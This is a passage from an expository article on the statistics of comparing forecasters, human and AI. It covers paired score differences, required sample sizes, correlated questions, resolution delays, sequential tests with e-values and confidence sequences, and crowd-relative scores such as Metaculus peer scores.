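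Forecasters often read the same news and make the same mistakes, which makes them easier to compare. Shared errors leave Anna's expected lead unchanged but bring the two sets of forecasts closer together, so luck has less effect on the difference in their scores. If the errors in the 15-and-10 case have a correlation of 0.5, the number of questions needed falls from about 1,100 to about 590.

### Why the comparison has to go question by question

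All of these numbers apply when the judge subtracts one forecaster's score from the other's on each question and then analyzes the differences. Checking only whether the margins of error around the two forecasters' average scores overlap ignores much of the evidence.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, use the example of distinguishing a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. If the true probability is 70%, the good forecast scores 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it does not, while the poor one scores 0.16 and 0.36. Both scores are worse when the event does not happen. Subtracting one score from the other on each question removes this shared movement, so the difference has a standard deviation of 0.09. Treating the scores as unrelated would give 0.20 instead. Telling the forecasts apart takes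 about 660 questions with the question-by-question comparison and five times as many if the scores are treated as unrelated.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives the extreme case of a forecaster who is always one percentage point closer to the outcome than a rival. Comparing their scores question by question can detect this advantage, while calculating a separate margin of error for each forecaster is much less likely to. The paper's own test shifts the score differences so that they average zero, then draws 10,000 random samples from them to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the real one.

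The method changed the conclusion when *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compared two versions of Claude Opus, Anthropic's language model, on about 1,500 questions from the betting site Polymarket. Version 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183 (95% interval 0.173 to 0.193), and version 4.6 had 0.192 (0.181 to 0.203). These intervals overlap heavily. But on the questions that both versions answered, the average difference was 0.009 and its interval excluded zero, so the older version had forecast significantly better.

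A judge who already has some results can skip the assumptions about true probabilities and measure the noise directly. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets out the general formula, which works for the log score or any other:

n = 7.84 × s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation of the score differences from question to question, and d is the lead that the judge wants to detect. Kotawala also checked five common formulas and calculators and warns that three of them can give half the correct number of questions. This happens if the user tries to adjust for shared questions by multiplying the output for separate groups by one minus the correlation, which looks like a natural adjustment.

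*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) compared language models' log scores before and after the models discussed their forecasts, using 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI systems. Depending on the set-up, s ranged from 0.117 to 0.308, so the smallest change that the study had an 80% chance of detecting ranged from 0.023 to 0.061. In the least noisy set-up, the observed improvement of 0.020 was statistically significant despite being smaller than 0.023. This is possible because an observed difference of about two standard errors is enough for significance, but the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

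### A margin that a judge can calculate in advance

The formula for Ben and Anna contains the true probabilities, which nobody knows. A judge can get round this because 4p(1 − p) is never more than 1. Let δ be the root-mean-square gap between two forecasters' probabilities on the N questions that both answered. As MacKay shows, the standard deviation of the difference between their average Brier scores is then at most

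δ / √N

This bound doesn't depend on the outcomes, so a judge can calculate it as soon as the forecasts are in and announce in advance what lead would count. If two people's forecasts typically differ by 10 points over 100 questions, the standard deviation is at most 0.01, and a lead of more than 0.02 is convincing. If their forecasts differ by 5 points, a lead of 0.01 is enough, but any lead is also harder to achieve. Even if one of them always gives the true probability, it takes about 3,100 questions to detect a 5-point gap on events near 50%.

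*Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) proves that, under mild conditions, the difference between two forecasters' average scores approaches a normal distribution centred on the true difference in their accuracy as the number of questions grows. The proof allows forecasts to depend on earlier outcomes, as a real weather forecast depends on whether it rained yesterday. It also does not require either forecaster to be right, unlike older tests that assumed perfect prediction.

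They applied the result to US National Weather Service rain forecasts for Queens, New York, between June 2007 and March 2009. The Service forecast each day's rain from one to seven days ahead, so they could estimate how much accuracy fell with each extra day of notice. The margins below use the cautious bound.

| Forecasts compared | Increase in Brier score with the earlier forecast | 95% margin |
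|---|---|---|
| 2 days ahead against 1 | 0.021 | ±0.010 |
| 3 days against 2 | 0.012 | ±0.011 |
| 4 days against 3 | 0.020 | ±0.012 |
| 5 days against 4 | 0.010 | ±0.011 |
| 6 days against 5 | 0.015 | ±0.011 |
| 7 days against 6 | 0.007 | ±0.010 |

Rain is easier to predict at shorter notice, but two of the six comparisons were inconclusive even with nearly 22 months of daily forecasts. This is partly because the bound overstates the standard deviation when events are unlikely. For events with a 10% chance, it does so by two thirds.

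MacKay applied a version of the bound, adapted to matches with three possible results, to a tournament that the mathematics department at the University of York held for the 2010 football World Cup. Players gave probabilities for a win, draw or loss in each of 64 matches. MacKay won with a Brier score of 0.298; giving each result a probability of one third would have scored 0.333. The runner-up, who had copied bookmakers' odds, was only 0.002 behind, and MacKay estimates that a convincing win would have needed a margin of about 0.02. In the two tournaments that used the Brier score, the gap between first and third place was below 0.01. MacKay concludes that each winner had probably been lucky, and that the leading players' rankings were accurate only to within about three to five positions.

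The effect of luck on the average score difference shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a lead one-tenth of the required size needs a hundred times as many questions. A lead of 0.002 would need about 6,400 matches to be convincing, or 100 World Cups of 64 matches each.

### Checking the formulas by simulation

A simulation can show how often the better forecaster wins, because the true probabilities are known. Nikos Bosse ran one in 2023 for Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*. Each run drew 1,000 true probabilities uniformly between 0% and 100%, and an outcome for each. A perfect forecaster reported the true probabilities. Four others added random noise to their log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so the same noise moved a 50% forecast by more percentage points than a 95% one. Bosse scored everyone with the log score, compared each noisy forecaster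 with the perfect one question by question, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

With 100 questions and what Bosse calls a fairly large difference in performance, the test found a significant difference in fewer than half of the runs. The noisiest forecaster, whose average log score was 0.581 against 0.501 for the perfect one, beat the perfect one in about 8% of 50-question tournaments. A forecaster with half as much noise, whose probabilities were off by 6.5 points on average, beat it in about 24%. The small-error approximation of the signal-to-noise ratio gives 7% and 24% for Bosse's design, so it works well even with 50 questions.

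A reader suggested a simpler check that needs no simulation. Suppose every event has a 45% chance, one forecaster always says 45% and another always says 55%. The forecaster who says 55% is worse, but wins whenever more than half of the events happen. The binomial distribution gives a 24% chance of this for 51 questions and 8% for 201. The formula for Ben and Anna gives the same figures.

Another reader asked whether a difference matters if 100 questions are too few to detect it. Bosse replied that being consistently off by 10 percentage points does matter. How much it matters depends on how often somebody will use the forecasts. An insurer who relies on the worse forecaster for thousands of policies pays for the error on every one, even if a 100-question test would have missed it. Somebody who needs advice on one decision has much less to lose by picking the wrong forecaster.

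Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, derive the same formula for the luck in a score difference to plan a contest between AI systems and Polymarket prices. They assume events with probabilities near 50% and a 15-point gap between the AI system's forecast and the market's. They test for a lead in only one direction, which lowers the multiplier from 7.84 to about 6.2. On these assumptions, detecting a Brier lead of 0.02 takes 348 questions, a lead of 0.01 takes 1,392 and a lead of 0.005 takes 5,567.

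Their table also lists just 14 questions for a lead of 0.10, but it keeps the forecasts 15 points apart as the lead grows. For the AI system to lead by 0.10 with that gap, the market would have to be wrong by about 41 points and the AI system by about 26, which would be very unusual on a busy market.

They then simulated a contest of 50 rounds with about 350 forecasts per system. Three of the systems based their forecasts on the true probabilities, with some noise, instead of on the market price. All three finished ahead of the market, by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of the leads was statistically significant, so the results alone gave no good grounds for calling any of them better than the market.

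### Questions that share an outcome

Everything so far assumes that the questions are independent, which is rarely true in real tournaments. In 2024 Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm cases of a particular strain of mpox before the end of the year. The more widely the strain spread, the more of the answers would be yes, so a forecaster who expected it to spread could gain or lose on all 15 questions at once.

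Suppose the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then larger than it would be for independent questions by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because each question shares some of its luck with the n − 1 others. The n questions therefore carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

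As n grows, the equivalent number of independent questions approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With a correlation of only 0.02, 100 questions are worth 34 independent ones, 500 are worth 46 and 5,000 are worth just under 50. Fifty independent questions give 80% power to tell a forecaster from somebody who is always right only if the forecaster's errors average at least about 32 points. In a tournament with this correlation, no number of extra questions would reveal a difference between typical errors of 15 and 10 points.

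The same ceiling appears whenever people count repeated measurements as new ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined language models that rated the same items several times. For the model with the most correlated ratings, going from ten ratings per item to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123, and no amount of further rating could raise it above 1.130.

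How much the evidence from related questions overlaps depends on the correlation between score differences, as Kotawala's treatment of grouped questions makes clear. This correlation can be much smaller than the correlation between outcomes. Suppose two mpox questions tend to resolve the same way. If Ben gives a higher probability than Anna on both, luck favours the same person on both and the evidence overlaps. If Ben is higher on one and lower on the other, a wide outbreak helps him on one question and hurts him on the other, so the luck partly cancels. Related questions are therefore most misleading when one forecaster is consistently more alarmed than the other about the whole subject.

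A tournament that covers many subjects usually provides more independent evidence than one in which all questions are equally correlated with each other. If questions come in unrelated groups of m, and ρ is the correlation within a group, the effective sample size is n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Twenty subjects with ten questions each and a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 71 independent questions, and adding new subjects raises that number without limit. Very similar questions still add little. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of how well language models recommend industrial maintenance, each rule produced about 45 questions, with an average correlation of 0.90 within a rule. Accounting for this correlation reduced thousands of questions to the equivalent of about 130 independent ones and increased the margin of error on a model's accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

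Judges seldom know ρ, and a short record is too noisy to measure it well, so tournament organisers choose a rule instead. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes a cautious one, which gives every event the same total weight however many questions it produces. Metaculus proposed a compromise for its own tournament of AI systems. In a group of N logically related questions, each gets a weight of

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

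Metaculus counts three related questions as 1.5 and 64 as about six. Fifteen would count as 3.75, the same value that the formula for effective sample size gives with a correlation of about 0.21. Metaculus uses the total weight, instead of the number of questions, to calculate the margin of error. It acknowledges that the weights are partly subjective.

The choice had a large effect on the rankings. One AI system rose from 13th to 6th when Metaculus applied the weights, because three bad results on related questions about geomagnetic storms now counted as 1.5. Another fell from 18th to 36th, although it had forecast on more than 100 questions. Metaculus took these moves as a sign that the rankings still contained far more noise than most people, including its own staff, would expect.

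If the right weights are unclear, a judge can calculate the result twice, once counting every question separately and once counting each group as a single question. If the questions within each group are positively correlated, the right result lies between the two. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (Sikder and Pillutla, 2026) applies this idea to rankings of AI models that predict series of numbers, such as sales or temperatures. One popular ranking uses 97 tests, but these come from only 28 datasets, so Sikder and Pillutla counted 28 independent pieces of evidence. Neighbouring models in the top ten were so close that separating a typical pair would take about 48 times as many datasets. In another ranking, all nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten could be told apart when each of 2,554 series counted separately, but only five could when the series were grouped into 23 subject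 areas.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that when there are few groups, the standard methods for grouped data give margins of error that are too small, and that corrections help but still depend on which groups are in the sample. A tournament with 200 questions on only four subjects shows who was better on those subjects, but it gives little evidence about who would be better on a fifth.

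## How long that takes: resolution delays and testing as results arrive

The Good Judgment Project had 481 questions over four seasons of about nine months each, or about 120 questions a season, according to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). At that rate, collecting 100 resolved questions takes most of a season. Collecting about 800, enough to detect a constant 10-point error on events near 50%, takes more than six seasons, at one season a year.

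The table converts the earlier sample sizes, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at 120 questions a season.

| Typical errors, worse and better forecaster | Questions needed | Seasons |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 points | 130 | 1.1 |
| 20 and 10 points | 290 | 2.4 |
| 10 and 0 points | 530 | 4.4 |
| 15 and 10 points | 1,100 | 9 |
| 12 and 10 points | 6,600 | 55 |

These figures assume that both forecasters answer every question, which volunteers rarely do. Atanasov and Himmelstein analysed 515 forecasters, who had answered an average of 113 questions each over one or more seasons. If two people each answer a random half of the questions, they have a quarter of the questions in common, and the wait rises from the nine seasons in the table to 37.

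### Why more questions do not always shorten the wait

Half of the project's questions lasted 81 days or less, but a minority of much longer ones raised the average to 110 days. At that length, an organiser can get enough results sooner by asking more questions each month. An organiser who launches 20 four-month questions a month has 100 results after nine months, because launching them takes five months and the last batch takes another four to resolve. Launching 40 a month cuts the total to six and a half months.

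With ten-year questions, the same effort cuts the wait from ten years and five months to ten years and two and a half months. Even if the organiser launched a thousand questions on the first day, the full results would take a decade. One pandemic, war or financial crisis in that decade could also affect hundreds of answers at once, so the effective sample size could be far smaller than a thousand. Three-month questions spread over several years are less exposed to any single shock. A 40-year career contains only four non-overlapping ten-year periods, and some questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament run to 2100.

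### Why early results mislead

For long questions that ask whether something will happen by a certain date, scoring only those that have already resolved gives badly biased results, because a "yes" can come at any time but a "no" usually can't be confirmed until the deadline.

Suppose 100 separate events each have a true 30% chance of happening within five years, with the same risk each year until the event happens. The yearly risk is then 6.9%, since 0.931⁵ is about 0.70. One forecaster says 30% on every question and another says 60%. The table gives the expected number of resolved questions and the Brier scores on them.

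| End of year | Resolved "yes" | Resolved "no" | Score of the 30% forecaster | Score of the 60% forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 13 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 30 | 70 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

For more than four years, the worse forecaster appears to be far ahead. A significance test would not catch the error, because the 60% forecaster scores better by the same 0.33 on every question resolved so far, so the differences don't vary. More questions would make the wrong conclusion look stronger. A forecaster who said 100% every time would have a perfect score until the deadline.

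In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact chance of each. Whenever Lehmann checked the results before all the deadlines had passed, the forecaster's probabilities seemed too low. The apparent error disappeared after the last deadline.

A few such questions are enough to distort a real record. Lehmann collected 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus in August 2024 and found 35 whose scheduled closing dates were still in the future. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. The 35 made up 1.7% of the total, but including them raised the frequency of "yes" outcomes for given forecasts by 1.47 percentage points. That could make a well-calibrated forecaster look too cautious, or hide another's exaggeration. Metaculus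 corrects for this in its public track record.

The bias favours whichever answer can arrive early, which is sometimes "no". In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) cite a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. By 2025 it had resolved "no", but it could not have resolved "yes" before 2026.

They are concerned with researchers who test AI systems on questions that have already resolved. A system with access to the test date can deduce the answer to such a question without forecasting. At least 3.8% of the questions in a test set by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% in one by Tao and colleagues.

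### Forecasters who respond to the delay

The timing of scores can also change what people forecast. Someone who cares less about a score the longer it takes to arrive has a reason to exaggerate the chance of an early event, because the penalty for a wrong "yes" comes last. In the five-year example, suppose a forecaster correctly believes the chance is 30% and receives each Brier penalty at the end of the year in which the question resolves. Their best report is 35% if each year of delay makes a penalty matter 10% less, and 42% if each year makes it matter 20% less.

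Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, found strong evidence in tournament data that forecasters adjust their predictions to this incentive. Existing forecasts therefore probably overstate the chance of such events happening early. A judge can remove the selection bias afterwards by dropping questions, but cannot recover what a forecaster honestly believed. In the example, holding back every score until the five-year deadline would remove the incentive, because both outcomes would then be scored at the same time. But Hoga and Lehmann conclude that, in general, it is inherently difficult to reward these forecasts in a way that keeps them honest.

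### Scoring long questions fairly

The simplest remedy is to score a question only once its scheduled closing date has passed, even if the answer has been known for years. Paleka and colleagues propose an equivalent rule for AI tests: keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

This rule is safe but slow. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the probabilities of large earthquakes in different parts of California over the next 30 years. In 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the Survey had given less than a 10% chance of one above magnitude 6.7. Lehmann uses this case to show why nobody can fairly score the forecasts as published until 2038. Someone scoring them earlier could assume that the risk was constant, which turns 10% over 30 years into just under 4% by 2019, but the score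 would then depend partly on that assumption.

It is better to ask from the start for the probability that each event will happen by each of several dates. In the five-year example, a forecaster who gives 60% and assumes a steady risk would give each event a 16.7% chance of happening in the first year, while the accurate forecaster would give 6.9%. After a year, all 100 of these one-year forecasts can be scored, and about 93 of the events will not have happened. The accurate forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.064 and the other's is 0.074, so the expected order is now correct, though luck would still reverse it about 4% of the time. The expected lead is 1.9 standard deviations after one year, compared with 3.3 if the judge waits five years and scores only the original question.

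An organiser can avoid collecting a whole schedule of probabilities by publishing separate questions about the same event with deadlines of, say, one, two and five years. These should not count as three independent results, because an event in the first year settles all of them. Asking again each year about the events that have not yet happened avoids most of this overlap, since each answer depends only on what happened that year. In either case, the early scores show who judges the near future well, but the same people may not judge the distant future well.

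### What goes wrong when a judge keeps checking

Even when results arrive fairly, a judge who watches them come in will want to keep testing whether the leader's advantage is convincing yet. The usual 5% limit on false winners holds only if the judge fixes the number of questions in advance and tests once. A lead that is only luck rises and falls as questions resolve, so each extra test is another chance to catch it above the threshold, and a judge who stops at that point won't see it shrink again.

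Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, measured the effect by simulating two equally good forecasters answering 600 questions. A standard test at the 5% level, run after 150, 300 and 450 questions as well as at the end, produced a false winner 12% of the time. The highest rate in their simulations was 15%. If the judge kept testing forever, the test would be certain to produce a false winner eventually.

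Judges can make this mistake without noticing. Henzi and Ziegel point out that people often try a new method on a small part of the data and continue only if the results look promising.

A judge who plans only a few tests only needs to divide the 5% among them. Four tests, one at the end of each season, could each use a 1.25% level. The lead then has to exceed 2.5 standard deviations instead of 1.96, and an 80% chance of detecting a given difference in any one test requires about 42% more questions. Checking after every question requires a different method.

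### A running bet between two forecasters

Start with 1 unit of imaginary money. Each time a question resolves, multiply it by

probability A gave to what happened ÷ probability B gave to what happened

This is a bet against B. If A says 60% and B says 50%, the money grows by a factor of 1.2 when the event happens and shrinks by a factor of 0.8 when it does not. Now suppose that B is right, and write a and b for the two forecasts. The average factor is

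b × (a/b) + (1 − b) × (1 − a)/(1 − b) = a + (1 − a) = 1

So if B's probabilities are right, the bet is fair and the money does not grow on average. If many gamblers make this bet and stop when they reach 20, their average holding can't exceed the 1 unit each began with, so at most one in 20 of them can ever reach 20. This result, Ville's inequality, dates from 1939. It holds however often the judge checks the product, so a judge who rejects B's probabilities when the product reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of rejecting them if they are right.

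The product is the likelihood ratio behind the log score. It is an example of an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true.

If A correctly says 60% and B says 50%, the logarithm of the money grows by an average of 0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8), or about 0.020, per question. It needs to reach ln(20), which is 3.0, so the test takes about 150 questions on average. About half of such tests would finish within 120 questions, but one in ten would need more than 300.

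### Showing that A is better, not just that B is wrong

Rejecting B's probabilities doesn't establish that A's are better. Suppose the true probability is 54%, and B forecasts 50% while A forecasts 60%. B is closer and has the better expected Brier score. But the 5% guarantee holds only if B is exactly right, and here the product would reach 20 at some point in about half of all contests.

Henzi and Ziegel show how to test the more useful claim, that A is a better forecaster than B. Under the Brier score, two forecasts do equally well on average when the true probability is halfway between them, here 55%. Each factor in the product therefore compares A's 60% with 55% instead of 50%, which gives 0.60/0.55 = 1.09 if the event happens and 0.40/0.45 = 0.89 if it doesn't. The money grows about a quarter as fast, and the test takes about 590 questions on average, or nearly five Good Judgment Project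 seasons.

That calculation sets the bets as if A were exactly right. When A exaggerates, betting on A's full probability wastes money, so Henzi and Ziegel recommend betting on a probability between the midpoint and A's forecast. A poor choice slows the test down but cannot make it invalid, provided the judge chooses before seeing the outcome. Their method needs no assumption about how the events come about, but it misses more real differences than a standard test with a fixed number of questions.

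They tried it on forecasts of rain at Brussels, Frankfurt, London Heathrow and Zurich airports between 2007 and 2017. They compared three statistical methods for correcting the output of weather models: a general-purpose method, one designed for rain, and a simplified version of the rain method that ignores how much the weather models disagree. For forecasts one day ahead at Brussels, the general method had a Brier score of 0.107 and the simplified one 0.118, and the product reached about five billion. At London the scores were 0.135 and 0.139, and the product finished at 15, just short of the usual threshold. (These figures come from the end of the data, with no early stopping.)

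At Brussels, the full rain method beat its simplified version by only 0.001, and a standard test of whether one method is better on average found no significant difference. The product still reached about 130 because it tests the claim that the simplified method is at least as good on every single day. Small advantages for the full method on some days can be enough to reject that claim.

### Better on average

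In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) imagine a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival on Sundays and much worse on the other six days. Almost anyone would prefer the rival, but a powerful enough test will reject the claim that the rival is always at least as good, because the rival is worse on Sundays. Choe and Ramdas therefore test whether one forecaster is better on average over the questions so far.

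Their main tool is a confidence sequence, a running margin of error around the average lead. A 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing the true average lead at all moments at once, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at a single moment chosen in advance. A judge can therefore check after each question and declare a winner as soon as the whole interval lies on one side of zero.

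The method makes no assumption about how events or forecasts change over time, but it requires scores with an upper and a lower limit. The Brier score has both, but the log score can be used only if the judge caps it, which makes the score improper, or uses a rescaled version. In a simulation of 10,000 events whose probabilities changed abruptly, the ordinary interval missed the true average at some point far more often than 5% of the time, while the confidence sequences never missed it.

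The extra protection makes the margin wider. In the simplest version, which treats the size of the luck as known, the 95% margin after n questions is

√[(n + r) × ln(400(n + r)/r)] / n

standard deviations of a single score difference, where 400 is 1/0.05² and the judge chooses r in advance to make the margin narrowest at a particular n. At best this is 3.04/√n, compared with 1.96/√n for an ordinary interval. To have the same 80% chance of detecting a difference at that point, the judge needs nearly twice as many questions. In return, the judge may stop earlier if the lead becomes clear, or continue if it does not.

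Choe and Ramdas applied the method to 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing Las Vegas betting odds with the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight. The odds were better by between 0.0006 and 0.0027 on the Brier score, and their lead was clear after roughly 10,000 games. Baseball produces that many results in about four years, but at the Good Judgment Project's pace it would take more than 80 years.

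They also reanalysed the airport rain forecasts. At Frankfurt, Henzi and Ziegel's product for the general method against the simplified one had reached about 160 billion for forecasts one day ahead, but the test of average performance was still inconclusive. At Brussels, the general method was clearly ahead in 2012, no longer clearly ahead from late that year until late 2015, and ahead again from 2016. Declaring it the winner in 2012 would have been fair for the forecasts up to then, but would not have guaranteed that it stayed clearly ahead over the next three years.

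Following the evidence over time can therefore show when a forecaster went wrong. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, used e-values to check the calibration of inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. One family of models was overconfident. Its US forecasts failed worst around the 2008 financial crisis, and its euro-area forecasts did so when prices rose sharply after the pandemic. A single test over the whole period can miss such episodes, because forecasts that are too low for a while and too high later may look well calibrated overall.

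### Questions that are open at the same time

The argument for the running bet assumes that each question resolves before the next bet. That holds for daily rain and for most baseball games, but forecasting tournaments have dozens of questions open at once. Suppose two questions always resolve the same way and each has a 50% chance of "yes". B says 50% on both, and A says 60% on both. The money is multiplied by 1.44 if both resolve "yes" and by 0.64 if both resolve "no", for an average of 1.04. The bet is no longer fair to B, and over many such pairs the money would grow on average even though each of B's probabilities is right on its own.

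Henzi and Ziegel, both on their own and with Arnold in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021), split overlapping forecasts into separate chains. For monthly forecasts made three months ahead, one chain contains the first, fourth and seventh forecasts, another the second, fifth and eighth, and so on. No two forecasts in a chain overlap, so the product along each chain is a fair bet, and the judge averages the products. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) notes that this average is valid evidence if the judge is willing to wait for the outstanding outcomes before deciding. Grob and colleagues describe a stricter rule that lets the judge stop immediately. It averages the highest value that each chain has reached and raises the threshold, from 20 to about 135 for forecasts 12 months ahead.

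Splitting the evidence makes it much weaker. At Frankfurt, the full rain method led its simplified version by 0.003 for forecasts one day ahead and 0.002 for forecasts five days ahead, but the product fell from about 2,400 to 3.2. Henzi and Ziegel attribute such declines to the averaging. The difference between the methods was significant in both cases under a standard test.

The loss would be much greater in a tournament like the Good Judgment Project's. With about 13 new questions a month, each open for 110 days on average, about 48 are open at any time. Splitting the questions into 48 chains would give each chain only about ten in four seasons. If A correctly says 60% and B says 50%, the average of the chains would reach only about 1.5. Multiplying the results of all 480 questions as if they were independent would typically give more than 10,000, but the 5% guarantee would then hold only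 if they really were independent.

Early resolution can also break the guarantee. In the five-year example, suppose a judge bets against the 30% forecaster and counts questions as they resolve. Each early "yes" multiplies the judge's money by 0.60/0.30 = 2, so it passes 20 after five of them, probably within the first year, even though the forecaster was right. To keep the bet fair, the judge must either count each question at its scheduled closing date or bet on one year at a time. On a yearly bet, a "yes" multiplies the money by 2.43 and a "no" by 0.89, and the judge counts both at the end of the year.

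A running bet therefore works best for frequent, short questions. When questions last for months and overlap, it is usually more efficient to test on one or a few fixed dates and to group related questions in advance. Either way, the judge should set a date for giving up, because two almost equally good forecasters may never produce a convincing lead, and a sequential test could then continue indefinitely.

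## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions, including AI systems

The tests so far subtract one forecaster's score from the other's on each question, which works only if both answered it. Volunteers choose which questions to answer and when, and an AI system released this year could not have answered last year's questions. When forecasters have answered different questions, comparing their average raw Brier scores can put the weaker one far ahead, and a longer record does not correct the mistake.

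### How a weaker forecaster gets a better score

Suppose Anna always gives the true probability and Ben is always 10 percentage points off. Some questions are hard, with a true probability of 50%, and others are easy, with a true probability of 5%. Anna answers mostly hard questions, and Ben answers mostly easy ones.

| | Expected score, hard question | Expected score, easy question | Questions answered | Average score |
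|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.250 | 0.048 | 80 hard, 20 easy | 0.210 |
| Ben | 0.260 | 0.058 | 20 hard, 80 easy | 0.098 |

Anna is better on both kinds of question, yet Ben's average is less than half of hers.

Ben can get the same advantage on a single question by waiting. Suppose a question is open for 100 days. For the first 80 days the best available probability is 30%, and then news moves it to either 5% or 95%. Anna forecasts from the first day, and her Brier score averages 0.178. Ben starts on day 81 and is still 10 percentage points off the best available probability, but his score averages 0.058 over his 20 days. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 studies of forecasting skill, 19 of which used a Brier score that leaves out the days before a person's first forecast.

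### Comparing each forecast with the crowd

The simplest correction is to compare each score with the scores of everyone else on the same question. The standardised Brier score does this in two steps:

standardised score = (Brier score − average Brier score on the question) / standard deviation of the scores on the question

If the average forecaster is off by 15 points, the crowd's expected score is 0.273 on a hard question and 0.070 on an easy one. After the subtraction, Anna is 0.0225 better than the crowd on both kinds of question and Ben is 0.0125 better, so Anna leads whatever mix of questions each of them chose. This assumes that the average skill of the people answering is the same for every question.

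Dividing by the standard deviation causes a less obvious problem. Suppose half of a large crowd says 10% and the other half says 20%. If the event does not happen, their scores are 0.01 and 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.015. If it happens, their scores are 0.81 and 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.085. Dividing by these numbers gives scores nearly six times as much weight when the event does not happen as when it does. A forecaster who correctly believes the chance is 20% then gets the best expected score by reporting about 4%, so the standardised score is not proper. Even if nobody exploits this, someone who says 4% ranks above someone who says 20%, on average. The distortion disappears when the crowd is near 50%. Subtracting the average without dividing avoids it.

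Another approach gives forecasters the crowd's median score wherever they did not forecast. Cultivate Labs, whose software runs the public forecasting site GJ Open, uses a version of this. Its Accuracy Score for a question that is open for T days is

Accuracy Score = (1/T) × sum, over the days with a forecast, of (own Brier score − median Brier score that day)

Days without a forecast add nothing, which has the same effect as filling them with the median. This treats people as if they would have matched the crowd on everything they skipped, so it moves less active forecasters' scores closer to the crowd's. Forecasters who are worse than the crowd therefore score best by not answering. If the crowd's score is 0.20, someone who would score 0.16 but answers only a quarter of the questions gets 0.19, and ranks behind a weaker forecaster who answers everything and scores 0.18.

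Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, object to how the Accuracy Score treats bad forecasts. In their example, two people give a 25% chance to an event that happens on the third day. The first person forecasts on both earlier days and scores 0.25 worse than the median. The second forecasts only on the second day and scores 0.125 worse. Schuler and colleagues would rank the first person higher, because forecasting is harder on the first day. Someone who had to act on the first day might disagree, since the crowd's forecast would have served them better than the early forecaster's.

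Metaculus compares log scores instead. Its peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and each other person's, multiplied by 100, with higher scores better:

peer score = 100 × [ln(p) − average of ln(pᵢ)]

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and the pᵢ are the probabilities the others gave. If three people say 80%, 60% and 40% and the event happens, they score +49, +6 and −55. Peer scores on a question add up to zero. A person's forecast doesn't affect the number subtracted from their own score, so the peer score stays proper.

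Its weakness is that it depends on the opposition. Suppose Ben, who is 10 points off on 50% events, competes against novices who are 20 points off. He averages +6.7. Anna, who always gives the correct probability, averages only +0.5 because she competes against experts who are 5 points off.

Metaculus also has to decide how to treat forecasters who answer few questions. In its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasting bots, two bots had average scores good enough for the top five but finished 21st and 41st because they had answered only 137 and 51 of the 297 questions. Metaculus ranks by the sum of peer scores, which treats a skipped question as an average result. This makes it harder to rank high by being lucky on a few questions, but the ranking then reflects effort as well as skill. For its continuous ranking of AI models, Metaculus estimates a single skill score for each model from its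 head-to-head results against the others, taking into account how strong each opponent is.

### Estimating how hard each question was

Statisticians can estimate everybody's skill and every question's difficulty at the same time. The usual model, known as two-way fixed effects, is

Brier score = forecaster's typical error + question's difficulty + luck

A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores. Suppose Anna and Ben have no questions in common, but Carl, who is always 15 points off, answered both Anna's hard questions and Ben's easy ones. Anna beats Carl by 0.0225 on average and Ben beats him by 0.0125, so the model correctly puts Anna 0.01 ahead of Ben. But luck in either comparison affects this estimate, so if each covers 100 questions, the estimate is only about as precise as a direct comparison on 50.

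The model assumes that the gap between two forecasters is the same on every question. Suppose Carl is only 5 points off on the hard questions but still 15 points off on the easy ones. Anna now beats him by 0.0025 and Ben beats him by 0.0125, so the model wrongly puts Ben ahead of Anna. More questions would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

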